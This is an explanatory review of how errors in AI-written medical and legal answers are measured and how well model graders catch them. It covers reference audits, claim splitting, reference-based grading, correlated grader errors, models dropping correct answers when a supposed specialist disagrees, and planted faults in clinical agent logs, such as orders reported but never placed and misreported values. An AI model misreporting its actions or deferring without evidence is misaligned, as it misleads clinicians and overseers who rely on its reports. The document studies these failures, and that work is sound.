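Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed no invented references and found attribution errors in three. This is strong evidence that OpenEvidence rarely makes up references, but the audit did not test whether the references support the tool's clinical claims.

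Jung and colleagues instead compared OpenEvidence's answers with Cochrane reviews. About 51% of the answers contained at least one claim that contradicted the relevant review, even though the tool was free to use it. Google's two AI search products did worse, at 56% and 59%. These figures don't contradict the audit, because an answer can cite a real article, describe it correctly, and still disagree with a review of all the research. They also don't show how often OpenEvidence's own references fail to support its claims, because measuring that would require someone to read the references.

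### Misattributed claims in clinical guidelines

People also misattribute claims. Jin and colleagues trained Med-V1, a small language model, to judge whether an article supports a statement, on a five-point scale from strong contradiction to strong agreement. They ran it on about 57,000 statements, each citing a single reference, from 6,152 articles containing clinical practice guidelines. It classified about 5% of the references as contradicting the statement.

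Two annotators reviewed 100 of these flags and confirmed 32. One guideline said that exercise before knee replacement surgery improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after the operation, but the cited trial found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks. More than half of the confirmed errors concerned how well a treatment works.

If a third of all the flags were correct, there would be roughly 900 such errors, or about 1.5% of the references. The estimate is rough because the annotators reviewed equal numbers of strong and partial contradictions, which were not equally common, and it leaves out any errors that Med-V1 missed. Since 68 of the 100 flags were not confirmed errors, the model is more useful for choosing which references to read than for deciding which are wrong. It uses only titles and abstracts, so it misses support that appears only in the full text.

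Even with the source in hand, it can be difficult to judge whether it supports a claim. In a check of Med-V1's training data, three people with biomedical training each judged 100 pairs of claims and abstracts on the five-point scale, then discussed their disagreements. Their first judgments matched the final consensus in 54, 57 and 69 cases. Reducing the scale to "contradicts", "unclear" and "supports" raised the number of matches to between 73 and 78. Much of the disagreement was therefore about degree, but about a quarter of the first judgments still differed from the consensus on the broader category.

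### What the split leaves out

Splitting works best when each fact is true or false on its own. A splitter might split the invented sentence "Patients take methotrexate once a week because they also take folic acid" into two claims, that patients take methotrexate once a week and that they also take folic acid. Both are true for most patients with arthritis, so the sentence passes. The error is in the word "because", which neither claim includes. A patient who believed it might conclude that the weekly limit doesn't apply to people who skip folic acid.

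*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking pieces slightly larger than single claims, called snippets. A snippet keeps together statements that depend on each other, such as a conclusion and its reasons, or a laboratory value and its normal range. Unrelated facts stay separate so that a false one isn't overlooked among true ones. Annotators grouped 5,755 atomic claims from 276 medical answers into 2,524 snippets.

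The researchers then asked six models to find the false items without looking anything up. The table shows F1 scores for four of them.

| Model grader | Atomic claims | Snippets made by people | Snippets made by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.321 | 0.431 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.340 | 0.389 | 0.350 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.235 |

Every model did better with snippets that people had made than with atomic claims. With automatic snippets, GPT-5.4 kept almost all of the gain, but Llama and GPT-4o did worse than with atomic claims. Weaker graders may have more trouble following longer passages or handling poor groupings. Grouping helped most with chains of causes and conditions, where GPT-5.4's F1 rose by 0.083.

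When the researchers restored context to each atomic claim so that it could stand alone, but didn't group the claims, they recovered only about a quarter of the gain on causal chains. The rest came from keeping the parts together. Grouping made no difference on a dataset of health claims, because nearly every item was a single sentence with little to split.

Some of the improvement could come from how F1 is calculated. Merging a false claim with true ones can make a larger share of the items false, and F1 tends to rise with that share even if the grader is no better at detecting false claims. The scores are also low. An F1 of 0.43 could mean that a grader finds 43% of the false snippets and that 43% of the snippets it flags are false. Letting GPT-5.4 search for evidence barely changed its score unless it could also decline to judge cases it was unsure about. When it could search and judged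 only the 61% of snippets it was most confident about, its F1 on the final test set was 0.552, compared with 0.491 for a version that judged every snippet without searching.

Snippets reduce the number of items to check, but the grouping costs money. The total cost was 19% higher than for atomic claims when GPT-5.4 did the grouping, and 34% lower when a small open model did it.

Splitting can also separate a claim from the patient details needed to judge it. A standard starting dose, for example, may be correct in general but dangerous for someone with kidney failure, and a grader who sees only the claim about the dose cannot detect the danger. The annotators labelled each snippet twice, once as a general statement and once for the person in the question, and the two labels differed for 124 snippets (4.9%).

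### Lost hedges and effect sizes

Shortening a claim can also change how strong it is. Suppose an answer says, "Low-certainty evidence suggests that the drug may reduce attacks from four a month to three." A careless splitter could turn this into "The drug reduces attacks," which drops both the uncertainty and the size of the benefit. If the research found a much smaller effect, a grader could still mark the short claim as supported and miss the exaggeration in the original answer.

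AI systems do make such errors when they summarise research. Jung and colleagues read 20 detailed records of AI agents at work and found failures in combining the evidence in 18 of them. For example, agents overstated the certainty of evidence that was "very uncertain", or gave effect sizes that did not appear in any source they had retrieved. The agents made these mistakes while writing their answers, before any splitting, but a splitter that dropped the hedge or the number would remove the part that was wrong. The researchers' step for restoring missing conditions is meant to prevent this. The doctors' high ratings suggest that it usually works, although the doctors did not rate hedges and effect sizes separately.

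TriQua attaches details to a central statement as labelled *qualifiers*. In the methotrexate reply, the statement would be that patients start at 7.5 mg, with "every day" and "by mouth" as qualifiers. A grader sees all three together and marks the part that is wrong. VeriScore would treat the sentence as one claim and give it zero, while TriQua would count three units and give it two out of three.

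In the TriQua study, Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 157 ChatGPT-written biographies in which people had already checked every fact. With the main model they tested, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker. TriQua was also the closest with four other models, but the improvements were small, and biographies are simpler than medical advice. Partial credit may also suit biographies better, because a sentence about someone's career is still mostly useful if the year is wrong, whereas a dosing instruction that wrongly says "every day" is dangerous as a whole.

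It may be better not to split short claims. The same researchers tested the methods on claims that came with the evidence needed to judge them. Checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua, 83.6% for VeriScore and 81.1% for RefChecker. With a smaller model, checking whole claims beat TriQua by four points. Splitting made the checks too strict, because a claim failed if the grader rejected any part of it. Splitting is more useful when an answer is long or when each part needs a different source.

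### From bad claims to bad answers

The same answers can have a very low error rate or a fairly high one, depending on whether the grader counts claims or answers. If a fraction *p* of claims are bad, an answer has *n* claims, and errors are independent, the chance that the answer contains at least one bad claim is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) provide data to test this in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* They studied eight systems that search legal texts and then write an answer. Each combined one of four language models with one of two search methods: BM25, which matches words, and E5, which matches meaning. They counted a claim as bad if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it.

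GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest rate of bad claims, 1.5%, on 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Its answers contained 17.9 claims on average, so the formula gives 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24%, as the share of answers with at least one bad claim. The observed share was 20.1%. The table shows the same calculation for all eight systems.

| System | Claims per answer | Bad claims | Answers affected if errors were independent | Answers affected |
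|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, BM25 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4, BM25 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 33% | 30.9% |
| Mixtral, BM25 | 10.1 | 3.4% | 29% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3, BM25 | 10.6 | 4.6% | 39% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4, E5 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 19% | 20.1% |
| Mixtral, E5 | 6.0 | 4.7% | 25% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5, E5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 42% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3, E5 | 9.2 | 9.5% | 60% | 48.3% |

Three of the systems each had bad claims in 20.1% of their answers, although the share of their claims that were bad ranged from 1.5% to 3.4%. GPT-4 with E5 made far fewer claims than GPT-5 with BM25, but its claims were bad twice as often. A user who wants an answer with no errors has no reason to prefer either of these two systems, but GPT-5 with BM25 gives more correct information per error.

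In all but one row, fewer answers were affected than the formula predicts, which suggests that bad claims tend to occur in the same answers. The counts for GPT-5 with BM25 show this more clearly. Of its 149 answers, 119 had no bad claims, 15 had one, 11 had two, three had three, and one had five. That makes 51 bad claims out of roughly 2,670, or 1.9%. The published rate is lower, at 1.5%, because Das and colleagues averaged the rates of individual answers, which gives the claims in long answers less weight. At 1.9%, the formula predicts that about 29% of answers would have at least one bad claim, but only 20.1% did.

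Unsupported statements seem to have clustered even more in the SourceCheckup study. About 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support. If these had been spread at random, 51% of responses with two statements and 83% of those with five would have contained at least one. Only about half of all responses did, so unless most were extremely short, many must have contained several. A reader who finds one unsupported statement in a response therefore has reason to doubt the others.

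Grader errors add up across an answer in the same way. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of good claims, an answer with 18 good claims has a 17% chance of getting at least one false flag. That is close to the 20.1% in the table, so a small change in the grader's accuracy could greatly change the answer-level rate. Experts checked the benchmark's questions and reference answers, but Das and colleagues leave expert review of the claim verdicts to future work.

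The published figures also contain an inconsistency. The ordinary count includes claims that the evidence contradicts or fails to support, while a stricter count includes only the contradicted ones, so the stricter count should never be higher. But on questions about a French-language civil code, GPT-5 with BM25 had contradicted claims in 16.6% of its answers and contradicted or unsupported claims in only 8.3%. Three other systems had the same problem. The two counts may come from different comparisons, and until that is clear, readers can't tell from them how many bad claims were false and how many merely lacked support.

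A legal expert wrote 142 more questions, half of them about the GDPR, and the new set changed which system did best. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 with BM25 had bad claims in 22.5% of its answers, about as often as before, although its answers were much shorter and 7.2% of its claims were bad. GPT-4 with E5 had bad claims in only 4.2% of its answers. The main findings about clustering and length don't depend on which system is best, but a buyer comparing products would need more than one set of questions.

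### When sources conflict or go out of date

All of these scores measure agreement with a source, and the source can be wrong. For Med-V1's training data, a model used one PubMed article to write the claim that aprotinin reduces blood loss in liver transplants more than another drug, aminocaproic acid. A second article reported the least blood loss with aminocaproic acid. A checker that retrieved only one of the articles would pass or reject the claim depending on which one it found. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the two studies' methods, sizes, and risk of bias, none of which Med-V1 assesses.

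Using Cochrane reviews as the reference avoids some of the problem, because their authors have already weighed the studies. But an AI answer based on an important newer trial could contradict a review and be right. Jung and colleagues note that Cochrane looks for new evidence every two years and that most conclusions stay the same, so newer evidence probably explains only a small share of the contradictions they found. Claims that a review doesn't mention are harder to interpret. Nearly every AI answer contained at least one, and some of those claims may be true and supported elsewhere.

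A system that corrects answers as well as grading them could also spread mistakes from outdated sources. Vladika and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite any claim it judged false based on a collection of guidelines. If a guideline still recommended a treatment that doctors had abandoned, the system could replace a correct claim with the old advice and cite a real guideline to support it.

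## Model graders with and without a reference answer

A grader with a reference answer does not have to search for sources. Someone qualified writes one correct answer to a question, and the grader compares every other answer with it. Many model graders have no reference answer and rely only on what they learned in training.

Szymanski and colleagues (2024) found that model graders agreed with dietitians and psychologists less than those professionals agreed with each other, and agreed more with lay users than with the professionals. The study had only 25 questions, and its figures are dated because the grader was GPT-4. It also did not establish why the model fell short. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested one possible explanation, that a model grades well only when it can answer the question itself.

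### Questions the grader can and cannot answer

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance and a reference answer for each. Writing and checking one question with its answer took about an hour. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test, and had six language models answer all 200, which gave 1,200 responses.

Three annotators marked each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure". The financial professionals marked the responses to their own questions. Annotators had the reference answer, could look things up but not ask a chatbot, and marked a response incorrect if any part was wrong. All three gave the same clear verdict on only 54% of responses. The researchers dropped the 14% with no usable majority and kept the other 1,036.

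Five of the six models then graded these responses. The graders had also answered the questions, so the researchers knew which questions each one could answer. The table shows kappa between each grader and the human verdicts.

| Grader | No reference, questions it can answer | No reference, questions it cannot answer | Human reference, questions it can answer | Human reference, questions it cannot answer |
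|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the graders were little better than chance on questions they could not answer. A human-written reference raised kappa on those questions to between 0.56 and 0.81. It helped so much that Qwen, a small model, graded better with a reference than GPT-4o did without one. (It is safer to compare the same questions with and without a reference than to compare the two kinds of question, because kappa also depends on how many of the responses are correct.)

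Having the grader write its own reference first did not solve the problem. In a second task, the graders saw one correct and one incorrect response and had to pick the correct one. With its own answer as the reference, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. With a human reference, it reached 0.92 and 0.83.

Some of the improvement may come from the study's design, because the annotators had the same reference as the graders and would tend to agree with them even where it was wrong. The result is strong evidence that a reference brings a model's grades close to an expert's, but weaker evidence that either grade is right.

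All five graders are now old. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, and current models would probably answer many more and so grade fewer of them badly. Newer models can also do well without a reference, as GPT-5 did in the study by Cecil and Freedman, where it caught most of the known errors in medical answers. But the weakness matters most on questions that the best models still get wrong, and developers write new benchmarks to find those questions. Krumdick and colleagues' results give no reason to expect a newer grader to be reliable there.

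### From solving to comparing

One of the finance questions shows the difference a reference answer makes. On 1 April 2023, Abigail leases telephones for two years. She pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 on 31 March in each of the next two years. The question is how the lease affects her 2023 accounts under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over two years, at $10,500 a year, and takes nine months of that, or $7,875. Abigail has paid only $3,000 of it, so the accounts also show that she owes the remaining $4,875.

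A person grading a response without the reference has to know that the standard allows this simple treatment for low-value items. Anyone who doesn't know that would find a response that records the $3,000 payment as the expense reasonable. A grader with the reference mainly needs to look for $7,875 and $4,875.

A grader without a reference may work out its own answer and pass every response that matches it. Suppose that answer is wrong, and that out of ten responses, four are correct, three contain the grader's mistake, and three contain other mistakes. The grader fails the four correct responses and passes the three that share its mistake, so it is right only about the three with other mistakes. Its kappa against the correct grades would be about −0.5.

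The graders did better than they would have if they had only matched responses to their own answers. A model can notice an arithmetic error in a response even if it would have answered the question wrong itself. But Krumdick and colleagues found that graders passed wrong responses more often when they had written those responses themselves, especially when they had no reference answer or used their own. A developer who used such a grader to train the same model would reward mistakes the model already tends to make.

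If a reference answer replaces expertise, people without training in the field should be able to grade with one. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence from Korean fire-safety rules. They collected 876 questions that people had sent to a government portal and the National Fire Agency's official replies. One person asked how to measure a storey with an open corridor when deciding whether it is a "windowless floor", a category that brings extra requirements such as sprinklers. Answering the question requires two laws, because the fire-safety decree refers to the building decree, which measures floor area from the centre lines of the walls. Anyone with the official reply can check whether a response gives this rule.

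GPT-4o answered questions from this collection and also graded the answers against the official replies. Two of the researchers, who work in data science, graded them independently using the replies and the relevant provisions. Their kappa was 0.88, higher than the 0.77 that legally trained graders reached in Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools, where no official answers existed. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differ and these two graders had helped to build the benchmark.

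GPT-4o's grades matched the human ones on 88.3% of the answers:

| | People marked it correct | People marked it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o passed it | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o failed it | 10.8% | 27.1% |

These figures give a kappa of about 0.74. GPT-4o caught 97% of the answers that people marked incorrect (27.1 of 28.0), but people agreed with only 72% of its "incorrect" grades (27.1 of 37.9). GPT-4o was stricter than the human graders even though it was grading its own answers, so an official reply may be enough to overcome a model's preference for its own work.

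An hour of an expert's time per question is a lot, but one reference can be used to grade every system tested later. Checking a model's draft may take less time than writing a reference from scratch. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference across the five graders. Overall kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed, and 0.46 with no reference. Using model answers this way only works where some model already has the right answer, and the researchers warn that a model's own references can increase its bias towards its own responses.

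### Material that the reference does not cover

When an answer contains something that the reference doesn't mention, the grader has to rely on its own knowledge. Suppose the reference for the methotrexate question is "once a week", and a chatbot writes, "Once a week, and double the next dose if you miss one." The schedule matches, so a grader that only compares the answer with the reference would pass it, even though the added advice is dangerous.

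*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) found errors of this kind with a recent grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers turned multiple-choice exam questions into open ones and used the official answers as references. The grader and six medical experts both used these references to grade answers from four language models. On 743 answers, the grader's kappa with the experts was 0.649.

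In the published totals, the experts passed 220 answers and failed 523, while the model passed 270. Together with a kappa of 0.649, these totals imply that the model and the experts agreed on about 84% of the answers. They also imply that the model passed roughly 83 (16%) of the answers the experts failed, and failed about 33 of the 220 they passed.

A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. In some, the answer included what the reference asked for but added unnecessary material that contained an error. In others, the answer used nonexistent medical terms, such as mixtures of Polish and English. The researchers conclude that model graders depend too much on overlap with the reference and often miss errors elsewhere in the answer.

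The experts agreed with each other far more closely, with a kappa of 0.921, but this comparison is biased in their favor. The kappa comes from only 15 control items per expert, and the researchers had already removed one expert who often disagreed with the rest.

In the Korean study, extra material caused the opposite mistake. Some official replies were brief, and GPT-4o tended to fail answers that gave more detail than these, even when people considered the answers correct. A longer reference would help in both situations, but no reference can cover everything a chatbot might add.

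Long legal reasoning is harder still to grade, because much of the grade depends on how well the parts fit together. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment. The official committee and GPT-4o both marked the three drafts, and GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

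| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total out of 100, committee | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| Total out of 100, GPT-4o | 88 | 90 | 85 |
| Legal provisions out of 30, committee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal provisions out of 30, GPT-4o | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Language and style out of 10, committee | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Language and style out of 10, GPT-4o | 8 | 8 | 8 |

To pass, candidates need 50 points and no fundamental errors. All three drafts failed under the committee's marks but passed comfortably under GPT-4o's. The two sets of marks were closest on language and furthest apart on the law. The committee found that Claude had cited articles that do not exist and that GPT-4.1 had "invented a problem not present in the case". Bielik, a small Polish model, had put a date on its judgment that was earlier than the appeal it was deciding. GPT-4o overlooked most such faults. It also scored the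 three drafts within 5 points of each other, while the committee's marks differed by up to 29.

Even with a reference, GPT-4o had to decide whether each cited article existed, whether it applied to these facts, and whether the reasoning held together, none of which it could do just by looking for a matching figure or rule. The criteria were also broad, with up to 30 points for the use of legal provisions as a whole. Narrower requirements, such as naming a particular article and applying it to a particular fact, would let the grader do more of the marking by comparing the draft with the reference. The evidence is thin, with three drafts and one grader from 2024. Karp and colleagues also report that even the committee at first found the drafts convincing, so human readers can be misled too.

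### When the reference is wrong

Reference answers that people haven't checked can contain the same mistakes as any other answer. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 MT-Bench references written by GPT-4 and found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15 of them.

To measure how much a wrong reference harms grading, the researchers edited correct references to reach a wrong answer in the same style. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, overall kappa with the human verdicts was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with the reference answer to an unrelated question, and 0.21 with the edited reference. Graders seem to ignore an obviously irrelevant reference, but a plausible wrong one misleads them into failing correct responses.

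A grader that followed the wrong references perfectly would have marked every correct response as incorrect, and its kappa would have been zero or below. The graders' kappas were higher partly because they sometimes compared responses with the references incorrectly, for example by stating that a response matched when it didn't. In some cases, a grader identified the reference as wrong and overruled it.

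Overruling the reference is useful when the grader is right, but a grader that does this can also reject a correct reference. Models grade much less reliably when the name in a reference has been replaced with a wrong one and they are asked to grade strictly against it, because they rely on what they learned in training instead. The usual prompts telling them to follow the reference do not fix this.

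Deliberately false references are an artificial test, but a model's knowledge can also conflict with a reference because the facts have changed. South Korea reorganised its fire-safety codes in 2022, and Chae and colleagues note that models often still give the old standards. A grader that relied on its memory instead of an up-to-date official reply would mark answers that state current law as wrong.

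A developer can't tell from a grade alone whether the grader followed the reference. It may help to ask the grader to grade each answer against the reference and separately note any doubts about the reference. An expert can then review the few doubtful references instead of thousands of answers. Correcting these references matters even with several graders, because an error in a shared reference can mislead all of them.

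### Graders that make the same mistakes

Adding model graders is cheap, and it would improve accuracy if the graders made different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether models with quite different designs make different mistakes. Two of the graders, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The other three, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were language models that reason before they answer. All five applied the same written criteria to 5,003 items from seven benchmarks.

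The researchers counted how often the language models gave the same wrong answer as a decision model that had been confident and wrong. Some matches would happen anyway, since a strict grader often marks things down. The researchers therefore estimated the expected rate of matches from how often each language model gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and correct grade.

| Confident errors of | Items | Language models repeated the error | Expected if errors were independent |
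|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | rating scales | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | rating scales | 86.5% | 47.9% |
| Decider | HealthBench | 44.4% | 24.8% |

Human raters often disagree on the rating scales, which cover qualities such as how good an essay is or how engaging a dialogue is. They disagreed on 62 of the 72 Jev errors where the researchers could check for disagreement, so some of these "errors" may be defensible opinions. Applying HealthBench's criteria, which are marked as met or not met, is closer to checking facts. Repeats are fewer there but still well above the expected rate.

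The HealthBench figures can be used to estimate how many errors a majority vote would miss. If three language models each repeated a given error 24.8% of the time, independently of each other, their majority vote would correct about 85% of the Decider's confident errors. If they each repeated it 44.4% of the time, the vote would correct only about 58%, and fewer if the three also tended to be wrong together.

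Panels of these graders were never significantly more accurate than the best single one. Letting a decision model grade the cases it was confident about and passing the rest to one of the three language models did little better. It gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. This did save money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as the decision models. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated the errors.

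The likely causes include similar training data, as well as grading criteria that leave out conventions the human raters knew. The Decider was also trained partly on examples that another OpenAI model had labelled. Whatever the cause, agreement among several model graders is weak evidence that they are right, and a correct reference adds information that another similar model does not.

### When a model hears that an expert disagrees

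Some systems have models discuss an answer or review each other's verdicts, so a grader may learn that another reviewer, perhaps a specialist, disagrees. Learning of the disagreement can make its grades worse. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, studied models that answer questions rather than grade answers, but both tasks involve deciding whether to keep a verdict.

They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions on biomedical research, scientific claims and contracts, each with an excerpt that should settle the answer. A model answered once and then reconsidered under three separate conditions. In one it was simply asked to think again. In another, the prompt said that another assistant had given the opposite answer. The third prompt was the same but described the other assistant as specialised in the field. The other assistant gave no reasons. Accuracy fell in all three fields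 after the supposed specialist disagreed:

| Field | Five models, before | Five models, after | Four newer models, before | Four newer models, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 87.3% | 79.3% | 90.4% | 87.3% |
| Law | 85.9% | 77.0% | 88.5% | 83.7% |
| Science | 86.0% | 82.8% | 89.8% | 85.4% |

The newer models answered a separate set of 250 questions from the same sources, with different prompts, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. Results also varied widely among the newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra lost 8.8 percentage points overall, while Claude Opus 4.8 rarely changed its answers and gained 0.4.

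Every one of the nine models changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, and eight still lost accuracy, because most of their first answers were right. If a share *a* of first answers is correct, and a model changes right answers at rate *h* and wrong ones at rate *b*, the change in accuracy is:

(1 − a) × b − a × h

Accuracy rises only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy, b is the chance that it corrects a wrong answer, and h is the chance that it abandons a right one. At 90% accuracy, b has to be more than nine times h. If the model starts with 90 right answers out of 100 and abandons nine of them, it has to correct nine of the ten wrong ones to break even.

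Disagreement alone led models to abandon many of their correct answers, even without the specialist label. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, abandoned 22.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 23.3% when it was labeled a specialist. The label had a larger effect on GPT-4o-mini, raising the share from 10.0% to 16.9%. When the anonymous and specialist assistants gave the same argument, the label made three older models change their answers 4 to 6 percentage points more often, and the four newer models 2 points more often on average.

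The experiment is harsh because the "specialist" always contradicts the model, and so is wrong whenever the model was right, which is nearly nine times in ten. A real expert would be wrong much less often. If a model is right 87% of the time, an expert is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, then the expert is right in about 74% of their disagreements, so the model should usually defer. Deferring to a label is dangerous when nobody has checked how reliable the source is, because another language model with "specialist" in its prompt may be no more accurate than the grader.

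This seems to conflict with graders overruling their references, but both may depend on how confident the model is in its first answer. A grader could reject a correct reference when it was confident and accept bad advice when it was unsure. Tang and Lin offer some indirect support. After the specialist disagreed, the five main models changed 16% of their answers on questions where models in an earlier screening had mostly given the same answer, and about 30% on questions where the screening answers were more divided. However, the screening did not measure how confident the tested models themselves were.

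To limit harmful changes, Tang and Lin told models to change an answer only if the excerpt itself supported the change. When the other assistant disagreed without giving a reason, this instruction cut the number of correct answers that three models abandoned from 171 to 76. It helped less when the other assistant gave a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 still moved to the wrong answer in 20.2% of cases where the other assistant argued for it, compared with 24.7% without the instruction, and the newer models showed no significant improvement.

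## Planted errors in clinical actions and research papers

To measure a grader's recall, researchers need to know how many errors a text contains, and in specialised fields they rarely do. Cecil and Freedman, for example, could count only the medical errors that some annotator or model had noticed. Researchers can instead insert known mistakes into a text that seems sound and count how many the grader finds. This gives its recall for errors of that kind, even if the text contains other mistakes that nobody knows about. Verma tested citation checkers this way by altering page numbers. Mutation testing in software engineering is similar: engineers put small faults into a working program to see whether its tests fail.

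### Pairing faulty records with sound ones

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in the work of AI agents that use electronic health records. The agents look up test results and place orders in MedAgentBench, a simulated record system with data from 100 de-identified patients. In one kind of task, an agent checks a patient's magnesium level and orders a replacement dose if the level is too low. The log of each attempt contains the agent's lookups, the system's responses, any orders and the final answer.

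Ghafouri started with 193 records that had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Agents had produced 137 of them, and Ghafouri scripted the other 56 from reference solutions. She then made 416 copies, each with a single fault added. In one copy, the potassium order might be for ten times the right dose. Another might leave out the laboratory lookup that should come before an order, with the order and the final answer unchanged.

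Six language models graded the sound and faulty records separately. Ghafouri compared the verdicts on each faulty record and its sound original using *paired discrimination*:

(pairs with only the faulty record flagged − pairs with only the sound record flagged) / all pairs

This score equals the share of faulty records flagged minus the share of their originals flagged. A grader that flags 85 of 100 faulty records and 10 of the 100 originals scores 0.75. A grader that flags everything has a recall of 100% but scores 0. Some models come close to flagging everything. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), Gemma 3 27B reported "clear errors" in almost every published article from eight journals, so it would appear to catch nearly any error planted in them.

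The six graders' average scores depended heavily on what they could see:

| Material shown to the grader | Discrimination, fault leaves the answer unchanged | Discrimination, fault changes the answer | Sound records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus lookups and orders | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
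| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

A grader that sees only the final answer can't detect a fault that leaves the answer unchanged. The models still flagged more than half of the records that had no errors. The system's responses helped because the models could compare reported laboratory values with them. Adding the agent's reasoning lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because a fluent explanation made a wrong value look justified.

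### Faults the graders caught and missed

Average discrimination was 0.75 with the full record, including the reasoning. The table shows the share of each type of fault that each grader caught.

| Fault | Faulty records | Average model grader | Majority of the six | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
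| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 49% | 35% | 100% | 70% |

Misreported values were the hardest errors for the models to catch. The average grader caught just under half of them, and a majority vote caught even fewer, because it misses any error that most graders miss. Graders did notice some of the errors they passed. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and in nine the grader acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. Clearer instructions about what counts as a fault might have changed those verdicts.

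The 95% for skipped checks is less impressive than it looks. Discrimination here was at most 0.74, so the models must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching records without the fault.

The benchmark's grader checks only answers and orders, so it passed all 38 records with a skipped check. The rule-based checker caught all 38 but none of the wrong codes. A record that fails either the checker or a majority vote of the models is very likely to be faulty, and the checker and the vote together caught 97% of the faults. But the checker had some advantage because Ghafouri had also used it to select the sound records.

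The one medically trained model, MedGemma 27B, scored lower than Gemma 3 27B, the general model it is based on (0.73 versus 0.81, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.02 to 0.14). Both flagged about 3% of the sound records, but MedGemma missed more faults, including four of the nine tenfold overdoses in the most dangerous category. The other five models caught all nine. One pair of models is weak evidence about medical training in general, but a buyer can't assume that a medical model will grade better.

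The best single model had a discrimination score of 0.81, and combining all six raised it only to about 0.85. The models' errors largely overlapped, as Rao and Callison-Burch also found for graders with quite different designs.

### Why rare errors defeat a good grader

Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of actions were faulty, only 25% of the best grader's warnings would be real. The share depends on three numbers: how common faults are, the grader's recall, and its false positive rate. Real warnings come from faulty actions and false ones from sound actions, so:

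odds that a warning is real = odds that an action is faulty × (recall / false positive rate)

If 1% of actions are faulty, the odds that an action is faulty are 1 to 99. If 25% of the grader's warnings are correct, the odds that a warning is correct are 1 to 3. The ratio of recall to false positive rate is therefore 99/3, or 33, so the grader is 33 times as likely to flag a faulty action as a sound one.

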